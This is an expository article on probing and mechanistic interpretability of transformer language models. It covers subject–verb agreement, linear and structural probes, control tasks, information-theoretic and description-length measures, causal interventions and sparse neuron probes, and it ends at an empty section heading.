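# Probing and mechanistic studies of language model internals: what they show about causal mechanisms

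## Transformers, hidden states and the claims a study of them can make

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers the model uses to compute those probabilities, and nobody specifies what any one weight should represent. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network has learned and how it arrives at its output. Its researchers have a large advantage over those who study brains, because anyone with the weights can read every intermediate value exactly, change any of them and run the model again.

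Reading the values inside a model and intervening on them give different kinds of evidence. To read them, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from those values. To intervene, they change the values and check whether the output changes. Many disputes in the field are about how much a successful reading reveals about the way the model produces its answer.

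Subject–verb agreement illustrates the difference. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", because it agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". A model that gets this right has to carry the subject's number from "keys" to the point where it predicts the verb.

### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens, one per word. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector that is the same in every sentence, and the model starts with one such vector at each of the five positions. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Pythia-1b, a small open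 model built for research, has 16 layers, and each of its hidden states has 2,048 numbers.

A layer adds to the hidden states and does not overwrite them:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F\big(h^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden states going into a layer and $F$ is what that layer computes, with different weights in each layer. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll this recursion in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to show that the hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a trace of "plural" can remain long after the last computation that needed it.

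$F$ has two parts. Attention is the only one that moves information between positions. Each attention head (pythia-1b has eight per layer) multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, "cabinet", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet". If "keys" gets most of the weight, whatever the value matrix extracts from "keys" reaches "cabinet".

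The other part, the feed-forward block or MLP, treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The function $\sigma$ sets negative sums to zero or close to it, and the result is the activation of one neuron. Each layer of pythia-1b has 8,192 of these neurons. For each neuron, $W_2$ then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

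The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden state at "cabinet" gives each token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model gets the agreement right if "are" scores higher than "is". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, count a pair of sentences as correct only if the model prefers "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". By that standard, the fully trained pythia-1b gets 94.8% of pairs right.

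### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the subject is plural". Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for structures that also affect the model's behaviour. By their definition, anything a probe finds is only a candidate feature until someone tests whether it affects behaviour.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers don't assume that each of the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state represents one feature. Their working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, that the model represents many concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. If $d$ is the direction for "plural", the model marks a plural subject by adding some multiple of $d$ to the hidden state $h$, and the projection $d^\top h$ gives the strength of the mark.

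The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, on which all features are directions, and a weak one, on which some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples that refute the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version can't be refuted this way, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. They propose limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one location, on one dataset. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

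Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, explain why a nonlinear model should represent features as directions. The unembedding and the value path of attention are linear maps. A linear reader computes $w^\top h$, so it responds only to the component of the hidden state along $w$. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output stage in place of the unembedding. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The argument is sound but limited, because it assumes that a linear part of the model reads the feature, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Experiments are still needed to establish which features the model reads this way.

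Superposition is the further idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart, and call them "plural subject", "French text" and "recipe". The dot product of any two is −½, so each feature leaks a little into the readings for the others:

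| Features present | Reading for "plural" | Reading for "French" | Reading for "recipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| plural, French | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| plural, French, recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, a reader that ignores negative values recovers it perfectly. With two the signal halves, and a French recipe with a plural subject cancels out and looks like a page with nothing on it. The scheme therefore pays only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. In 2,048 dimensions there is room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and the leakage per pair can be far smaller. The picture also shows why neurons would become hard to interpret: however one lays two axes across the page, at least one of them picks up more than one arrow. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis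 for large language models, and they cite work in which such neurons appear even where the network has dimensions to spare. (Sparse probing of single neurons supplies some of the evidence from real models.)

### What a probe computes

A linear probe is a single line of algebra:

$$\text{logits} = W h + b$$

The vector $h$ is a hidden state from the frozen model, $W$ has one row per class, and the class with the larger logit is the prediction. With two classes, only the difference between the rows matters, so the probe for grammatical number amounts to one direction and a threshold. To fit it, researchers run labelled sentences through the model, save the hidden states from one layer and position, and adjust $W$ and $b$ to make the predictions match the labels. They then score the probe on sentences not used for fitting. Neither step uses the model's own output. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers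 Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) used 4,000 hidden states of 768 numbers each from BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words.

### Four claims about a plural subject

Suppose the probe is right 99% of the time on new sentences. A researcher might then make any of four claims, each stronger than the one before: that the information is present in the hidden state, that it is linearly decodable, that the model uses it, or that we know the steps by which the model computes and uses it.

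Saying that the subject's grammatical number is present in a hidden state is a very weak claim. It means only that some function, however complicated, can recover the number from that state. The vector at "keys" already identifies the word before the first layer, so a lookup table could map it to "plural". A powerful enough nonlinear probe can act as that lookup table, in which case the probe computes the number rather than the model.

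Linear decodability concerns the format in which a hidden state encodes information. Lee and colleagues call information linearly decodable if a linear map with weights $W$ and bias $b$ can recover it with average error below a stated tolerance on a stated distribution of inputs. A probe's accuracy on held-out data is direct evidence of this, provided there are controls for what the probe could have learned by itself. Linear decodability also makes it more plausible that the model uses the information, because a linear map inside the model could pick up the same signal.

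A probe's accuracy cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a probe uses one direction in the hidden state to detect whether a sentence's subject is plural, with 99% accuracy. If every later weight that picks up that direction were set to zero, the hidden state at the probed layer would be unchanged and the probe would still score 99%, but the direction could no longer affect the verb the model predicts. Telling the original model from the altered one requires changing the hidden state along that direction and checking whether the predicted verb changes.

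Hao and Linzen did this. They found eight directions for number by training a probe, removing what it had found and training another, and then moved each hidden state across that subspace:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} \lambda_j b_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the coordinate of $h$ along direction $b_j$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ deletes the number information and $\alpha = 2$ produces its mirror image. Deletion should leave the model guessing, at about 50%. If the model reads the reversed sign as the opposite number, accuracy should fall towards zero, which is a far more specific prediction than "something will break". At layer 8, with every position altered, BERT went from 91.7% correct verbs to 84.6% incorrect ones. Altering words other than nouns and verbs along the same eight directions did nothing to the model's predictions for those words, while eight random directions raised its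 perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold. One reservation is that the headline figures come from $\alpha = 5$, which pushes the coordinates four times as far out on the other side as they began, though weaker settings gave qualitatively similar results.

Sometimes removing information that a probe can decode does not affect a model's performance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the truth, yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. A null result like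 the one for depth needs careful interpretation, because a second copy of the information may take over. In this case, further tests suggested that the depth and distance directions do help to compute the attention weights, so calling them "unused" would be too strong.

Something similar happens with real English. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, split the hidden states of Pythia-70m into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. Removing the plural features from the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, but only some of the features that mark plural nouns affected the verb. The matching singular features had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. A two-class probe would miss this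 because it draws the same boundary whether the model marks only plurals or both plurals and singulars.

### From use to mechanism

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) clearly demonstrates that six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, use a single axis in their late layers to control subject-verb agreement. Schiffman scored each test by AUROC, here the chance that a plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt does. AUROC was at least 0.91 when only the axis was kept, at most 0.25 when it was removed, and at most 0.10 when it was flipped. After "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

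All the same, this locates a control near the output. It leaves open how the number got there from "key", and Schiffman grants that necessity, sufficiency and control do not add up to a full account of a mechanism. (Removal is itself a little odd: pure erasure should give 0.5, so a score of 0.25 suggests that something else in the hidden state pushes towards the wrong verb.)

According to Yao and colleagues, a mechanism for subject-verb agreement has to store the subject's number, move it to the position of the prediction and favour the matching verb form there. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the same sequence. No single intervention can test all three steps, because disrupting any one of them stops the output, whatever the others do.

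Yao and colleagues combine several interventions. To test necessity, they replace a component with its average value and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct verb disappears. To test sufficiency, they swap in the component's value from the sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number and measure how far the preference moves towards that sentence's verb. They then alter a neuron at the subject twice, the second time holding fixed what a given attention head carries forward. Any part of the effect that disappears the second time must have travelled through that head. In pythia-1b, the main channel runs through 18 neurons and one head. Earlier in training, when the model's accuracy was already 99%, two other heads played this role, so accuracy alone would not have revealed which mechanism the model was using.

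Even when it rests on a set of interventions, a claim to know the steps in a model's computation depends on assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three for activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another input. They are that the chosen components cover every causal pathway, that the replacement does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and that the score reflects the property of interest.

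### Does probing count as mechanistic interpretability?

Barez and colleagues say that a probe on its own is not mechanistic. They ask for engagement with the model's internals and for causal claims that rest on interventions, and a probe alone provides only the first. Probing can become mechanistic when researchers use the probe's direction to intervene, but they recommend it mainly as a source of hypotheses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires explanations to identify causal processes and go beyond statistical correlation. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, place probes on the associational level, the lowest of three, below the interventional and the counterfactual. The history of the term also supports this strictness, since *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims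 to Generalise* (2026) points out that "mechanistic explanation" already meant an account of how causes produce effects before interpretability researchers borrowed it.

The word "mechanistic" is often used more broadly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four senses. The narrow technical sense requires a causal claim. The broad technical sense covers any exploration of a model's internals, including probing. The other two senses are cultural, one referring to a particular research community and the other to the whole field. Saphra also co-wrote the 2026 survey, so recognising the broad usage is evidently compatible with preferring the narrow one. The survey is slightly inconsistent, since its boxed definition requires only that a study examine internal computations in relation to behaviour, while the requirement for interventions appears elsewhere.

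The two camps disagree more about the definition than about the evidence. Under either definition, 99% probe accuracy alone is not enough to conclude that the model uses the plural direction to choose its verb.

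## What a probe's accuracy shows, and the controls it needs

A typical probing experiment fits a separate probe to each layer of a frozen model. The labels for a part-of-speech probe often come from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper English in which linguists have tagged every word. Researchers train the probe on about 40,000 sentences, use a smaller set to decide when to stop training, and measure accuracy on a third set that the probe hasn't seen. This gives one accuracy figure per layer. High accuracy is easy to get, and most arguments about probing are over what it means.

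### From image classifiers to parse trees

Researchers began training linear classifiers on intermediate layers around 2016, independently in language processing and in computer vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on images and compared their probes to thermometers because the probes take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. They probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the first of its 16 blocks misclassified 94% of new images. The error then fell at every block but one, reaching 31% at the last.

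Those probes predicted the same categories the network had learned to predict, so their scores track its progress towards its output. Part-of-speech probes are harder to interpret, because nobody trained the language model to produce tags. Alain and Bengio also found that the layers of a small, untrained network for reading handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random weights can make data easier to classify, so with either kind of probe, a claim about what a model has learned needs an untrained network for comparison.

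Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, made that comparison and went after something much richer than a tag. A dependency parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store", which stands right next to "was", is four links away. Their probe looks for a matrix $B$ that turns these tree distances into distances between hidden states:

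$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring the squared distance between any two words as close as possible to the number of links between them. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researchers connect its words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. They then count how many of those links are correct.

On layer 15 of BERT-large, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links. On ELMo, an older model that reads text with recurrent networks, it recovered 77.0%. A recurrent layer with random weights gave 59.8%, and linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. Letting $B$ map to more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions brought no further gain. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same hidden states, but they chose a weaker probe because it tests a definite claim about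 geometry. Hewitt's companion blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, acknowledges that a probe answers only a "proxy question", whether the model encodes a property in a form that this probe can extract.

### A probe may learn the task itself

With nearly a million labelled words to train on, a powerful probe can turn into a lookup table that needs nothing from the hidden state except which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a part-of-speech tag at random and attached it to every occurrence of that word. If "cat" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere. No grammatical knowledge helps with this control task, and the only way to do well is to identify the word and look up its tag. They then defined

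$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, the results for three probes were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, hardly changed this, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did. Allowing the probe only a few neurons is another way to limit it. In predicting each word's parent in the parse tree, however, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe. Some of that gain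 may come from real syntax that a simple function cannot extract, but the nonlinear probe also scored 93.0% on the control version of the task, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone.

Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gives slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely on word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer. A randomly weighted network reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the second layer's, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

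These figures also reveal a weakness in control tasks, which assume that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe scores about 76% on random tags with the untrained network, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. The probe and the random tags were of the same kind each time, so the control score must depend partly on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had ranked it the most selective.

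Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising probes for memorising, because knowing a language involves a good deal of it. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

Researchers still use this method despite these objections, and now adapt it to whatever shortcut worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among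 states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes on the main layers had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the hidden states genuinely encode the property, which is a little too strong because each control rules out only the shortcut it targets.

### Processing cannot add information

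Pimentel and colleagues have a deeper complaint, which starts from a theorem. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells us about another. The data processing inequality says that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Let $T$ be a grammatical property, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the hidden states. The model computes $R$ from $S$ alone, so the hidden states cannot contain more information about $T$ than the sentence does. In terms of mutual information, $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which is a mild assumption, $S$ can in principle be recovered from $R$, and the two quantities are equal. The same is true of a network with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information English sentences contain about $T$, and its result would be the same for BERT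 as for the random network.

The theorem also undercuts the preference for simple probes. A probe $q$ with cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ on held-out data gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, because a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. It also follows that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding the information.

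Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT gave the higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, by 8.8% at most. For dependency labels, it did so in all eleven, by up to 12.2%. In the other six languages, the estimated difference for parts of speech was negative. A true difference could never be negative, because one could discard the context in BERT's vector and look up the fastText one. They attribute the negative results to finite training data, which is surely right, but it means that even their powerful probes were measuring how easily information can be extracted as well as how much is there.

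The natural reply to the theorem also appeals to how easily information can be extracted. Alain and Bengio had made this point in 2016 by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal how accessible information is, and they call for a rigorous definition of accessibility.

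Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, supply one. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their tags, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the scheme, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed. Both train identical probes on those, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, at a cost of $-\log_2 p$ bits for a tag to which the probe gave probability $p$. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. With $K$ possible tags and the data split into blocks $D_1, \dots, D_S$, the total is

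$$L = |D_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{n \in D_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_n \mid h_n)}$$

where $|D_1|$ is the number of tags in the first block, $h_n$ is a hidden state, $y_n$ is its tag, and $p_{j-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the later blocks are cheap. A second version charges for the probe's own weights, and the two gave similar results.

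On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths differed far more clearly, at 96 and 515 kilobits. At layer 0, where each word's vector doesn't depend on context, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity would be negative. But the real tags still had a shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302.

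Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's first two layers differently for parts of speech. Encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits from the first layer and 115 from the second, so the first is better by description length, but the second has higher selectivity. The rankings differ because word identity helps to predict a tag. Description length includes that help in the layer's score, whereas selectivity is meant to subtract it. The right measure depends on whether the researcher wants to know how available the tag is or whether the layer represents it separately from the word.

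V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds ease of extraction into the definition of information. It replaces the ideal observer with a stated family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(T \mid R)\big]$$

The first term is the best that the family can do without seeing $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the quantity is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, processing can increase the quantity, because a layer can make classes linearly separable that weren't before. The theorem then no longer makes probing pointless, but every result is relative to $\mathcal{V}$. For claims about mechanism, the sensible choice of $\mathcal{V}$ would be the functions that the model's later components can compute, and this is a better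 argument for linear probes than simplicity is.

### Decodable information may be idle

None of these remedies shows whether the model uses what a probe can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021). They trained pre-transformer networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and probed them for verb tense, subject number and object number. In their control datasets, the chosen property never varied, so it could not help with the answer. Probes could still decode it from the trained networks. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors and had little to do with the task. In additional synthetic tasks, probes decoded the property well above chance even when it varied as random noise.

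So a network can carry a property through to its final representation because nothing in training removed it. The models were small and old by present standards, but information can persist even more easily in a residual stream. Probe accuracy is much the same whether or not the network uses the property, though the finding does not show that decodable properties usually go unused. Amnesic probing tests for use directly by deleting a property and measuring the effect on the output.

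Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a related mismatch during training. They followed 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic properties through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, measuring decodability by selectivity. For each property, they also calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a control probe. Decodability usually climbed and then levelled off. Sensitivity for parts of speech peaked early, between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000, and then declined, though it stayed above zero. Sensitivity peaked before decodability rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This sensitivity measure is a gradient, which describes only very small changes, so it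 is weaker evidence than an intervention, but it shows that a property's relationship with the output can change while its decodability stays flat.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with more readable parse trees in their hidden states make fewer grammatical mistakes, as one might expect if the trees help models get grammar right. They studied 32 open models, from 14 million to 8 billion parameters, and trained three linear syntax probes on the Penn Treebank: Hewitt and Manning's, a variant that limits how the matrix can reshape the space, and one that predicts which word each word depends on. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates", and a model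 passes if it gives the grammatical version the higher probability.

The design follows several warnings from *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2022 review of the method. Belinkov asks for controls against confounders and warns that a complex probe may learn the task itself, and that a probing result may reflect the dataset rather than the model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used linear probes, trained them on one dataset and applied them to another. They also subtracted each word's initial vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of word meaning. Their main confounder was the model's general quality, since a better model might have better hidden states for every purpose. To measure it, they trained a fourth probe to recover distances between GloVe vectors, which are word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech.

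Across the 32 models, none of the three syntax probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe came closest, with $p = 0.117$ and an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049, while the probe for each word's parent had $p = 0.998$. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, including subject–verb agreement, the syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement (such as matching "herself" to "Mary"), and only two of the three did so. The GloVe probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, although there is no grammatical reason it should, so an isolated significant result for a syntax probe is suspect too.

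Agarwal and colleagues then checked single sentences in four hard sets of pairs, comparing whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as the link from subject to verb, with whether the model passed that same pair. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time for most models, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they passed.

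The comparison across models is weaker evidence than it looks. An adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and a correlation in a sample that size must reach about 0.35 to be significant. The models' overall scores also vary little, with most between 78% and 86%. The comparison could easily have missed a modest real relationship. The sentence-level results are harder to dismiss, because they compare successes and failures within one model.

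Even so, Agarwal and colleagues go too far in concluding that their result removes the need to ask about causal use. Their probes test for an entire parse tree in the linguists' format. A model could use a few directions encoding the subject's number to choose the right verb form, as Hao and Linzen found in BERT, even if a probe recovers its parse tree poorly. The results are strong evidence against treating a parsing score as a measure of grammatical ability, but much weaker evidence about whether a given model uses a given piece of syntax. Detectors of lies and harmful requests face a similar measurement problem when they pick up surface wording.

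### When a probe supports a causal conclusion

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) try to state when a probe's accuracy supports a causal claim. They use a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables in a process affect which others. Their example is a 350-million-parameter transformer trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Each training text includes the first grid, the last grid and the instructions, but not the grids in between, though knowing them would help to predict the next instruction. They train a probe to predict these intermediate grids from the model's hidden states.

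The rules of the robot's world affect the probe's accuracy by shaping the language model's training text, the probe's training labels, and the labels used to score the probe. Only the first of these affects what the language model learned. To isolate that effect, one could train a second language model on text from a world with different rules and measure how much the probe's accuracy drops, but this is far too expensive for large models.

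Jin and Rinard keep the language model and change the probe's labels instead. They take the same programs, work out the hidden grids under different rules, and train a second probe on those. Write $\mathrm{acc}(M, M')$ for the accuracy when the language model trained under rules $M$ and the probe under rules $M'$. They prove that if

$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M') > 0$$

then some of the accuracy came through what the language model learned, provided that $M'$ is a valid baseline. That requires the alternative labels to be at least as easy as the real ones, both for a model that trained under the matching rules, $\mathrm{acc}(M', M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M, M)$, and for one that trained under the other rules, $\mathrm{acc}(M, M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$. A control task has a similar purpose, but its random labels come with no such guarantee. In the grid world, Jin and Rinard found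 evidence that the model had learned to represent the hidden grids, in a way that generalised to new sequences of instructions.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that are hard to check, because both refer to a language model trained under $M'$, which the method is meant to save researchers from training. The method also needs a believable alternative world. For a robot, that means a different set of rules, but for parts of speech, Jin and Rinard admit that it is unclear what text would look like if "dog" were really an adverb. They establish that the training data affects the hidden states. Whether those states then affect the robot's next instruction is a separate claim, and testing it means changing the hidden states.

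## Finding single neurons with sparse probes

A sparse probe may use only a handful of neurons, whereas the probes described so far can draw on every number in a hidden state. This leaves it little capacity to memorise and gives researchers specific neurons to study. If one neuron out of thousands predicts whether a text is in French, for example, they can examine that neuron and switch it off. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes to search for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features fell into ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and facts about people. The researchers wanted to find out which features have a dedicated neuron and which share neurons with other features.

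### Choosing a few neurons out of thousands

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero weights:

$$\hat{z} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in an MLP, and $S$ is the set of neurons the probe may use.

The probe reads neurons rather than entries of the residual stream because the MLP's function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special coordinates, or a "privileged basis". In the residual stream, rotating every hidden state and adjusting the matrices that read and write them to match would give essentially the same model, so nothing ties a feature to any one entry. Rotating the neurons' values, however, can change what $\sigma$ does. Suppose $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so that it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45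 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which $\sigma$ doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Features that share a neuron also interfere with one another, which favors aligning features with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it.

Choosing $S$ is hard because the 8,192 neurons in one layer of pythia-1b make about 92 billion possible sets of three. The fastest method compares each neuron's average activation on examples with and without the feature, and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. Adaptive thresholding starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats until only $k$ remain. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues also used a solver that can prove that no other set of $k$ neurons fits the training data better.

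They scored probes on unseen examples by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive calls that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Averaged over models and features, with the best layer for each, some of the methods compared as follows:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 3 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Seconds |
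|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a dense probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal solver | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The solver's guarantee adds almost nothing here. It is also limited, because the solver considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and often hit its 60-second limit at larger $k$. A probe on eight randomly chosen neurons scores 0.755, so a decent score doesn't show that a probe has found anything special.

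Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, and low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. A probe for verbs in general found a neuron with high precision and low recall, which fired on most verbs but not passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category. Low precision is ambiguous evidence, though, because it also occurs when a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

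### "Social security" and the evidence for superposition

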